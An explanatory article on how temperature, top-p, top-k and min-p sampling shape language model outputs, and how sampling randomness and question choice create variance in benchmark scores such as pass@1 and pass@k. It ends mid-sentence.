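# Temperature and top-p in language model evaluation: score variance and the spread of early errors

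## How a language model writes an answer and how a benchmark scores it

Temperature and top-p are settings that control how much chance affects the text a large language model produces. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers and outside testers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for checking the answers. Because chance affects every answer, the same model often gets a different score when an evaluator asks it the same questions again.

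### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. The text that the model has to continue is its context. In a chatbot, the context includes more than the user's question. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. The software puts a standing instruction to answer concisely and correctly before the question, and the model receives both as a single string.

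From the context the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The softmax function converts one into the other. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the sum of them all:

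P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ)]

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the calculation with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words:

| Next word | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
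| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", and e to the power of 0.3 is about 1.35, so "all" is about 1.35 times as probable. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities.

This calculation yields one token. To write a whole answer, the software adds that token to the end of the context, has the network compute new logits from the longer context, and picks the next token. It repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text or the answer reaches a length limit. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might give "Charles" a high probability as the first token. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token.

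Once the software adds a token to the context, the token stays there, and the network uses it to compute every later token, just as it uses the user's words. If the software had picked the wrong first name, the rest of the answer would have had to continue from that name.

### Choosing a token

At each step, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. A separate decoding rule then picks the token, and an evaluator can change this rule without changing the model.

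The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the example above, it would pick "all", and in principle it gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Over a hundred draws, "all" would come up about 44 times and "that" about 8 times.

Temperature and top-p both change how the software draws each token. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more uneven, and one above 1 makes them more even. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Top-p restricts the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. At a temperature of 1 with no top-p restriction, the software samples from the model's own distribution, so these settings are a natural baseline.

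The decoding rule alone can greatly change what a model writes. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced top-p. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and generated continuations under different decoding rules. When they searched for a continuation with high overall probability, the text repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and when they sampled from the unmodified probabilities, it drifted into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". GPT-2 was very weak by current standards, and a modern model would be unlikely to fail so badly under either rule, but the network still supplies the probabilities and the decoding rule still determines how they are used to choose the text.

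Sampling also explains why the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that in two attempts the first ten tokens match and the eleventh differs. The network then computes the probabilities for the twelfth token from a different context in each attempt, so they differ too, and the answers can diverge further with each draw. The two answers may reach the same conclusion in different words, or one may be right and the other wrong.

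### How a benchmark makes a number

Benchmarks vary greatly in size. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. The procedure is much the same for both. The evaluator sends each question to the model, the model produces an answer, called an attempt, a grader marks the attempt right or wrong, and the evaluator averages the marks.

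The grader is usually a program, and what it checks depends on the kind of question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) used three benchmarks that cover the common kinds. The grader checked the chosen option for multiple-choice questions, the final answer for mathematics, and, for programming, whether the code passed a set of unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its output). Code needs tests because many different programs can do the same job, so comparing it with a single reference solution would reject correct work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the programming benchmark HumanEval, which grades code this way and has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

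To score a response to a mathematics question, the grader must first find the answer in the text, so evaluators prescribe a format. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), the prompt for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, requires the response to end with "The final answer is" followed by the answer. The grader then compares the answer with a reference answer. The AIME grader in *HippoSpark* (2026) accepts any answer that is mathematically equivalent to the reference, so it would accept 0.5 if the reference were 1/2.

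Most of the text in such a response is the chain of working, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A prompt can ask for this reasoning, as when Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, added "Let's think step by step" to their AIME questions. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of working before it answers, often with checks and corrections. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer in its evaluation, and at any temperature above zero each token is a separate random draw.

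Graders of this kind generally don't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns full marks. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, were concerned about lucky guesses on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number. When a model got a problem right in fewer than 3% of its attempts, they had GPT-5 review the reasoning as well.

A run is one pass of a model over all the questions of a benchmark with fixed settings. If each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong answer 0, the run's score is the share of questions answered correctly. On a benchmark of 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few different answers can change the score considerably. Zhu and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 64 times on AIME 2024 with the same settings. The average score was 31.2%, but individual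 runs ranged from 20.0% (six correct answers) to 43.3% (thirteen).

### One question answered five times

A single question shows where the variation comes from. A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 17 rolls; how many are left? The correct answer is 19. Suppose that a weak model answers five times at the same settings, as follows:

| Attempt | Trays times rolls | Minus rolls sold | Final answer | Mark |
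|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 17 = 19 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 32 | 32 − 17 = 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 17 = 19 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 17 = 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 17 = 19 | 19 | 1 |

An evaluator who does a single run sees only one of these rows. The model's success probability q is the chance that it answers this question correctly in one attempt at these settings. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1, but each run is marked either 0 or 1, so the first row alone would suggest that the model can solve the problem, and the second alone that it cannot.

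Three correct answers out of five suggest a q of 0.6, but five attempts are too few to estimate q precisely. A model with a true q of 0.3 would still get exactly three right about 13% of the time, and a model with a true q of 0.8 would do so about 20% of the time. More attempts improve the estimate, so Orly and colleagues typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each temperature they tested.

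In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats an evaluation as an experiment and writes the mark on a question as the sum of a fixed part and a random part. The fixed part is the model's average mark over endless attempts, which is q when answers are marked right or wrong. If q is 0.6, the random part is +0.4 for a correct attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. The random part averages out to zero over many attempts, but a single run attempts each question only once, so it remains in that question's mark.

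Real questions cover almost the whole range of q. Chen and colleagues give three examples from HumanEval for their model Codex, an early code-writing system from OpenAI. Codex had a 0.9 chance of writing a correct function to add 1 to each number in a list, a 0.17 chance for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.005 chance for one that undoes a simple letter-shuffling code. A benchmark of just these three questions would have an expected score of about 36%, although a single run can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Wu and colleagues found an AIME problem that the small model Qwen3-4B solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts, which puts q even lower, near 0.002. Even that many attempts give only a rough estimate, because with a q of that size, a batch of 1,024 would contain no correct answer about one time in seven.

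The most common benchmark score, pass@1, is the average of q over all the questions, which is the expected score from one attempt at each. A single run gives a noisy estimate of it. Evaluators often average several runs and still call the result pass@1, so readers have to check how many runs were averaged.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q) multiplied by itself k times, so

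pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over its questions. It rises quickly with k. The Codex problem with a q of 0.17 has a pass@10 of 0.84, and the one with a q of 0.005 has a pass@100 of 0.39. On all of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is meaningful when something, such as unit tests, can pick out the correct attempt. For a user who asks once and reads one reply, pass@1 is the relevant number.

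Since q is unknown, evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen and colleagues do this by counting combinations. The five attempts at the baker's problem form ten possible pairs, and only one pair (attempts 2 and 4) contains no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 into the formula as q would give 0.84, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, with estimates that are too low on average.

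### Steps and turns

The two wrong answers in the table get the same score, but their errors occurred at different steps. A step is one operation in a longer task, here a single calculation, and each attempt has two. In attempt 4, the model multiplied correctly but made a mistake in the second step. In attempt 2, it made a mistake in the first step, then subtracted correctly using the wrong number. Once "32" was in the context, the model could reach the right answer only by correcting the first step. Early errors like this matter more when a reasoning model writes a long answer, which may have hundreds of steps.

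The same can happen across a conversation. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and the context for each new reply normally includes the earlier turns. If the user then asks what the remaining rolls would bring in at $2 each, a model with 15 in its context is likely to answer $30. The correct figure is $38, so the reply is wrong even though the question was clear and the new calculation was right.

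Anyone who reports or relies on a benchmark score faces two questions. How do temperature and top-p change the score and its variation from run to run? How does an early mistake affect later steps and turns, and would a lower temperature help limit the damage?

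## What temperature and top-p do to the choice of each token

Temperature acts on the logits before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The software divides every logit by the temperature T:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / [exp(u₁/T) + exp(u₂/T) + … + exp(uₙ/T)]

Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, and dividing by a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. Raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then dividing by the sum of the results, gives the same distribution. The first step squares each probability at T = 0.5 and takes its square root at T = 2.

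Suppose only four tokens can come next, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Their squares are 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.435. At T = 0.5, the first token therefore has a probability of 0.36/0.435, or about 0.83. The last column of the table shows how many tokens a top-p of 0.9 would keep.

| Temperature | First token | Second | Third | Fourth | Kept by top-p 0.9 |
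|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 4 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or reduces a probability to zero. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Software can't divide by zero, so it handles this case separately. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, switches to greedy decoding at any temperature below 0.00001. As T grows without limit, all tokens in the vocabulary become equally likely, and the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero, as Orly and colleagues note.

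High temperatures have a stronger effect with a real vocabulary than the four-token example suggests, because thousands of unlikely tokens each gain a little probability. Suppose that one token has a probability of 0.999 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.001 equally. The software picks one of the 10,000 in 0.1% of draws at T = 1, about 18% at T = 1.5, and about 76% at T = 2.

### Top-p, top-k and min-p

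Top-p removes unlikely tokens altogether. At each step the software does the following:

1. It sorts the tokens from most to least probable.
2. It adds up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches at least p.
3. It sets the probability of every remaining token to zero.
4. It divides the probabilities of the kept tokens by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws from them.

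If S is the total probability of the kept tokens, each of them ends up with

P′(token i) = P(token i) / S

At T = 1 and p = 0.9, the probabilities of the first two tokens in the example add up to only 0.85, so the software also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.95. After rescaling, the three tokens have probabilities of about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. Holtzman and colleagues called the kept set the nucleus, which is why top-p is also called nucleus sampling.

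Top-k, an older rule, keeps a fixed number k of the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities in the same way. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every step. After "She picked up the", hundreds of nouns might be reasonable, and a small k would exclude most of them. After "Charles" in an answer about *The Origin of Species*, almost all the probability is on "Darwin", and a large k would include many unsuitable tokens. The nucleus changes size with the distribution, and in their experiments it usually held between one and a thousand tokens.

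Min-p, a newer rule, compares each token with the most probable one. It keeps token i if

P(token i) ≥ m × (probability of the most probable token)

where m is a number between 0 and 1. With m = 0.1, the cut-off in the example at T = 1 is 0.06, so min-p removes only the fourth token. When the top token has a probability of 0.95, the cut-off rises to 0.095 and min-p keeps nothing else.

### The order of operations

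The table above shows that temperature and top-p interact: the same top-p of 0.9 keeps two, three or four tokens depending on the temperature. This assumes that the software applies temperature first. If it applies top-p first, it always chooses the kept tokens from the distribution at T = 1, and temperature only changes the probabilities among them. The two orders give different results:

| Settings | Temperature first | Top-p first |
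|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5, top-p 0.9 | 0.85, 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02, 0 |
| T = 2, top-p 0.9 | 0.43, 0.28, 0.17, 0.12 | 0.49, 0.31, 0.20, 0 |

At T = 2, the fourth token is chosen about one time in eight if temperature is applied before top-p, and never if top-p is applied first. The order also matters for min-p, but not for top-k, because temperature doesn't change which k tokens are most probable.

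Researchers often assume that temperature is applied before top-p. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, defines the nucleus on the probabilities after temperature scaling. With this order, a low temperature and a moderate top-p can remove all randomness from a step. At T = 0.3, the probability of the first token in the example rises from 0.60 to about 0.95, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only that token.

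Serving software differs in the order it applies these steps. vLLM applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. The server mistral.rs also starts with temperature, according to its documentation page *Sampling parameters*. llama-server, the llama.cpp server popular for running models on personal computers, applies temperature last by default. Debian's *llama-server* manual page gives the order as top-k, top-p, min-p and then temperature, with a few more specialised filters in between. A high temperature is therefore safer in llama-server, because it can't bring back tokens that the filters have removed. An evaluator who runs the same model with T = 2 and top-p 0.9 in vLLM and in llama-server is sampling from two different distributions.

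The order of top-k and top-p also matters. vLLM applies top-k first, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens and then applies top-p. FlashInfer, a library that vLLM can use for this step, has the same default but also offers a "joint" mode that applies both filters at once. For the four tokens at T = 1 with k = 2 and p = 0.7, applying top-k first leaves two tokens with rescaled probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29. The first alone reaches the top-p threshold, so the choice is greedy. If both filters use the original probabilities, the first token has a probability of 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the second token is kept as well.

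### The model's own distribution

Only the baseline settings, T = 1 and top-p = 1, leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities unless they are equally likely, and a top-p below 1 removes tokens. With the baseline settings, the software draws each complete answer with the probability the model assigns to it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

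Training shapes this same distribution. Developers first adjust a model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a large body of text. Later training changes the distribution further, for example to make answers more helpful.

Setting temperature and top-p to 1 can leave other filters on. By default, llama-server uses a temperature of 0.80, a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, so an evaluator who changes only temperature and top-p still samples from at most 40 tokens, with the min-p filter also applied. The value that disables a filter also varies between servers. Top-k is off at 0 in llama-server but at −1 in nm-vllm, a variant of vLLM, according to nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters* documentation. SGLang, another server, takes several of its defaults from the model's own configuration, according to its own *Sampling Parameters* documentation, so leaving a setting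 blank may not turn truncation off there either.

### What truncation removes

Top-p removes at most 1 − p of the probability at each step, so a top-p of 0.95 removes at most 5%. Its effect is clearest when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the model in the baker's problem gives "36" a probability of 0.97 as the product of 3 and 12, and "32" a probability of 0.02. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only "36", so the model can't make the error. If "36" had a probability of only 0.90 and "32" had 0.06, top-p would keep both, and rescaling would slightly raise the probability of each.

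*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical explanation for why removing unlikely tokens improves text, even though the model learned its probabilities from real text. A network condenses the context into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, and computes the logits for the whole vocabulary from that list. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the list, the network can't represent every pattern of probabilities. Some errors are unavoidable, and the network gives some probability to tokens that should have none.

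Finlayson and colleagues proved that a probability cut-off can exclude every token that could never come next, if the model's errors are limited in size. Suppose the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that could come next add up to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least 0.95 in total. That leaves at most 0.05 for any impossible token, so sampling only tokens with a probability above 0.05 excludes it. In general, if the model underestimates the logarithm of any token's probability by at most δ, a cut-off of 1 − exp(−δ) is high enough.

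The same cut-off also removes good tokens. If 25 surnames could follow "Taylor", each with a probability of 0.04, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would exclude them all. Top-p at 0.9 would keep 23 because its cut-off moves with the distribution. With top-p, though, the guarantee holds only at steps where the cut-off is high enough. The proof also doesn't establish how large δ is for a real model. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" probability of a token in natural language is hard to define, and they used the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. Their result explains why truncation can work, but an evaluator can't use it to choose a value of p.

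### Rare tokens in long answers

Even if the tail is small, a long answer is likely to include a token from it. Suppose that very unlikely tokens hold 0.1% of the probability at each step. The chance of avoiding them for 1,000 tokens is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so an answer of that length contains at least one of them 63% of the time. An answer of 30,000 tokens, which a reasoning model may well write, would contain 30 on average.

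Most of these draws do no harm. An unlikely token is often an unusual way to say the same thing, such as "Thus" where the model would nearly always write "So", or a line break in an odd place. The model can usually continue sensibly after such a token. A draw is harmful when it changes something the rest of the answer depends on, such as a digit or a minus sign. If one tail draw in 20 were harmful, about 5% of 1,000-token answers would contain one.

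Lowering the temperature removes the tail almost as thoroughly as truncation does. In the earlier example, 10,000 tokens share 0.1% of the probability. At T = 0.7, their combined share falls to about one in a million, so the chance of drawing any of them in 1,000 tokens is about 0.1%.

Neither setting protects as well against a mistake to which the model assigns a high probability. If the correct digit has a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%, a top-p of 0.95 keeps both. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the wrong digit's probability to about 16%. If the wrong digit is more likely, at 55% against 45%, the same temperature raises its probability to 60%, and greedy decoding picks it every time.

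### Greedy decoding and the most probable answer

Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which has a probability of 0.6, or token B, which has a probability of 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B there is only one. Each text that begins with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while the text that begins with B has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses A, so it produces a text less than a sixth as probable as the one that begins with B.

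A lower temperature makes this worse. At T = 0.5, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.69 and that of B falls from 0.4 to 0.31, so the most probable text, which begins with B, comes up less often than at T = 1. Software applies temperature to each token separately, so a lower temperature favours likely texts only indirectly. If the software could apply the same temperature to whole texts, squaring each text's probability and rescaling, the probability of the text that begins with B would rise to 0.82.

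Whether this lowers a benchmark score depends on the final answers the endings give. If all ten endings after A give the same final answer in different words, that answer has a total probability of 0.6 and greedy decoding has picked the most probable answer. If they give ten different answers, the most probable answer is the one that begins with B.

Finding the most probable text for certain would mean comparing far too many candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. Beam search is a common approximation that keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the most probable. If it kept two partial texts, it would find the text that begins with B in the example.

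However, a more probable text is not necessarily better. When Holtzman and colleagues had beam search keep 64 or more partial texts at a time, two versions of GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so short texts have an advantage.

### The experiments behind top-p

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p as a remedy for the two failures in their unicorn example, repetition and incoherence. To measure both on a larger scale, they gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then compared the passages with human text on several measures, including these three:

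- **Perplexity** is a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. At a perplexity of 10, its tokens are on average as hard to predict as a draw from ten equally likely options.
- **Repetition** is the share of passages that end with the same phrase at least three times in a row.
- **HUSE** combines people's ratings of how typical a passage seems with the probability that the model gives it. A higher score means that a classifier finds it harder to tell the passages from human text.

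| Method | Perplexity | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| T = 1, no truncation | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

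Greedy decoding got stuck in a loop in almost three-quarters of the passages. Sampling from the full distribution hardly ever did, but the text it produced had nearly twice the perplexity of human text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Drawing one of them leaves the model with a strange context, which makes its next predictions worse too.

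There is strong evidence that GPT-2 needed some randomness and some truncation, but weaker evidence that top-p is better than top-k, because a generous top-k of 640 came close to top-p on every measure. The HUSE scores are also for modified versions of both methods. Holtzman and colleagues mixed in 10% of the full distribution when they generated the passages for this test, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which had reduced the scores to almost nothing even though people liked the text.

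Holtzman and colleagues were also measuring how closely a text resembles human writing, which most benchmarks don't score. They distinguished open-ended writing from tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output and repetition is less of a problem. A mathematics question has one correct answer, so the best settings for writing a story may not be the best for answering it.

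### Repetition loops

Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurred in the context, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability of occurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, even those made of randomly chosen words.

A low temperature makes such a loop much harder to leave. Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token phrase and can break off at one point in each repetition, with a probability of 2% at T = 1. Escape would take 50 repetitions on average, or 1,000 tokens. At T = 0.5, the 2% shrinks to about 0.04%, and the average escape takes some 2,400 repetitions, or 48,000 tokens. Under greedy decoding the model never escapes, nor does it at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.95, because the repeated token's probability of 0.98 already exceeds the cutoff. In practice the chance of escape would also fall as the number of repetitions grows.

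This is a particular concern for reasoning models, whose long answers often return to the same equation or check. A model caught in a loop can reach its length limit before it gives a final answer, and the grader then marks the question wrong. Some developers advise against greedy decoding for their reasoning models partly for this reason. The 73.66% in the table comes from GPT-2 and is weak evidence about reasoning models.

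### The dispute over min-p

Andrew Baker came up with the min-p rule and shared it with hobbyists who run open models on their own machines, and it spread quickly. Baker, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) then claimed in *Turning Up the Heat* that it produces better and more varied text than top-p, top-k or plain sampling. Their evidence included human ratings and tests on GSM8K and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

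*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined that evidence and found that it didn't support the claim. For example, in tests where a language model judged the outputs and two scores were available, the original paper reported the higher score for min-p and the lower one for top-p.

Another problem was the number of settings tested for each method. Scores vary by chance, so a method tested at twenty settings is likely to have a higher best score than an equally good method tested at five. When the critics ran a broad range of settings and corrected for this, min-p no longer beat the older methods on the benchmarks. Baker and colleagues responded with a new human evaluation that used a different task and different rating criteria, but according to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* it showed no improvement either. Evaluators therefore have no good reason to expect higher scores from min-p than from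 top-p, though these results don't show that min-p is worse.

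## How sampling randomness enters a benchmark score

How much a score varies between runs depends on the model's probability q of answering each question correctly. The variance of the mark for a single attempt, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is q(1 − q). This is largest, at 0.25, when the model is equally likely to succeed or fail, and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

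A run's score is the average of N such marks. If the software samples each answer independently, the variances of the marks add up, and dividing the total mark by N divides its variance by N². This gives

run-to-run variance = [average of q(1 − q)] / N

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the score. Roughly two-thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the long-run average, and about 95% within two.

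Suppose the values of q on a benchmark are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of q is then 1/2 and the average of q² is 1/3, so the average of q(1 − q) is 1/6. With 30 questions, the standard deviation of the score between runs is √(1/180), or about 7.5 percentage points. With 500 questions, it is about 1.8 points.

Measurements on real benchmarks are similar in size. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which tested a model that critiques its own reasoning, reports AIME 2024 scores averaged over eight answers per question. Across 16 repetitions, these averages had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which implies about 2.0 × √8 = 5.7 points for a single run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports variation of 5 to 15 points for nine models, with the most variation on benchmarks of 30 and 40 questions. The upper end can't be a standard deviation from independent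 sampling alone, because that is at most 9.1 points on 30 questions, when q is 0.5 on every question. It may instead be the gap between the lowest and highest runs.

Evaluators often estimate run-to-run variance from the scores of a few runs, which is very imprecise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends using the marks on each question instead. If the model answers a question K times and a share s of its answers is correct, K/(K − 1) × s(1 − s) is an unbiased estimate of the variance of its mark on that question. Averaging these estimates over all N questions and dividing by N gives an estimate of the run-to-run variance. In Wang's example of 100 questions answered five times each, this estimate has about 1/500 the variance of the one based on the five run scores.

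### Two kinds of error

A benchmark score can estimate two quantities, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named in its February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

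Run-to-run variation is the only error in benchmark accuracy, and the evaluator can make it as small as they like by averaging over enough runs. Generalized accuracy also has an error from the choice of questions. Another 30 questions from the same source might be a little easier or harder for the model, and the evaluator can't measure the difference by rerunning the original 30.

Miller handles both errors by supposing that the benchmark's authors drew its questions at random from a very large population. The variance of a mark then has two parts:

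- The **within-question variance** is the average of q(1 − q), which comes from sampling the answers.
- The **between-question variance** is the variance of q itself, which comes from differences in difficulty.

If the average of q is m, the first part equals m − (average of q²) and the second equals (average of q²) − m². Adding them cancels the average of q², so the total is m(1 − m). In a single run, the total therefore depends only on m, the model's average score, however the variance divides between the two parts.

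If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the within-question variance is 1/6, the between-question variance is 1/12, and the total is 1/4. The table shows the resulting standard deviations in percentage points. Each value in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two values above it.

| Source of error | 30 questions, 1 run | 30 questions, 16 runs | 500 questions, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
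| Sampling of answers | 7.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Choice of questions | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Both | 9.1 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

Sixteen runs of the same 30 questions measure a model's accuracy on those questions about as precisely as one run of 500 questions measures its accuracy on those 500. They estimate its accuracy on new questions much less precisely, because repeating the runs does not reduce the 5.3 points of uncertainty that come from the choice of questions.

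The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where a candidate needs to know only those questions. A company that checks a new model against a fixed list of past failures is in a similar position. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability, so both errors matter. Wang also describes two models that answer 100 true/false questions without randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model is better on these questions, but the difference could easily reverse on another 100.

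Benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random from a well-defined population, so generalized accuracy is partly an idealisation. The calculation accounts for chance variation in which of many similar questions were chosen, but not for the possibility that the whole benchmark is unlike the work a user has in mind.

Evaluators usually report the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent marks follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that it works poorly for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5%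 of the time. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the method gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model can't make a mistake. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, would run from about 89% to 100%.

### What averaging can achieve

Resampling means answering each question K times and averaging the marks. It divides the within-question variance by K and leaves the between-question variance alone:

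variance of the score = (between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / N

In the example with q spread evenly, Miller shows that the score's variance with K answers per question is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one. Two answers per question reduce it by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. Adding more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, which would make a confidence interval about 42% narrower. Miller recommends increasing K only until the within-question variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-question variance.

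An evaluator can score some benchmarks without sampling. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct token, q, as the score. This equals the average score over infinitely many samples. The method doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning first, because q then depends on every chain of reasoning the model might produce.

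When new questions are available, adding them is usually better than repeating old ones, because new questions reduce both parts of the variance. Asking 30 questions 16 times each produces 480 answers and leaves a standard deviation of 5.6 points for generalized accuracy. Asking 480 different questions once each would reduce it to 2.3 points.

Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls to ask more questions and, once the questions ran out, to vary the wording of the prompt.

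Dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats can also work well. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this and uses disagreement between repeats to set the width of the interval. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 answers for each model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction was 30.6%.

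### Repeated runs on code problems

Real values of q are rarely spread evenly. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the variance for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's software checked the resulting 15,840 programs. The intended settings were a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9, although some providers didn't accept both.

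Most problems were either easy or nearly impossible for a given model. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little within-question variance to reduce by averaging over repeated attempts. For GPT-4.1 with the more detailed prompt, the within-question variance was 0.055 and the between-question variance was 0.188.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the possible benefit of repetition as a ceiling, the variance with one run divided by the variance with infinitely many:

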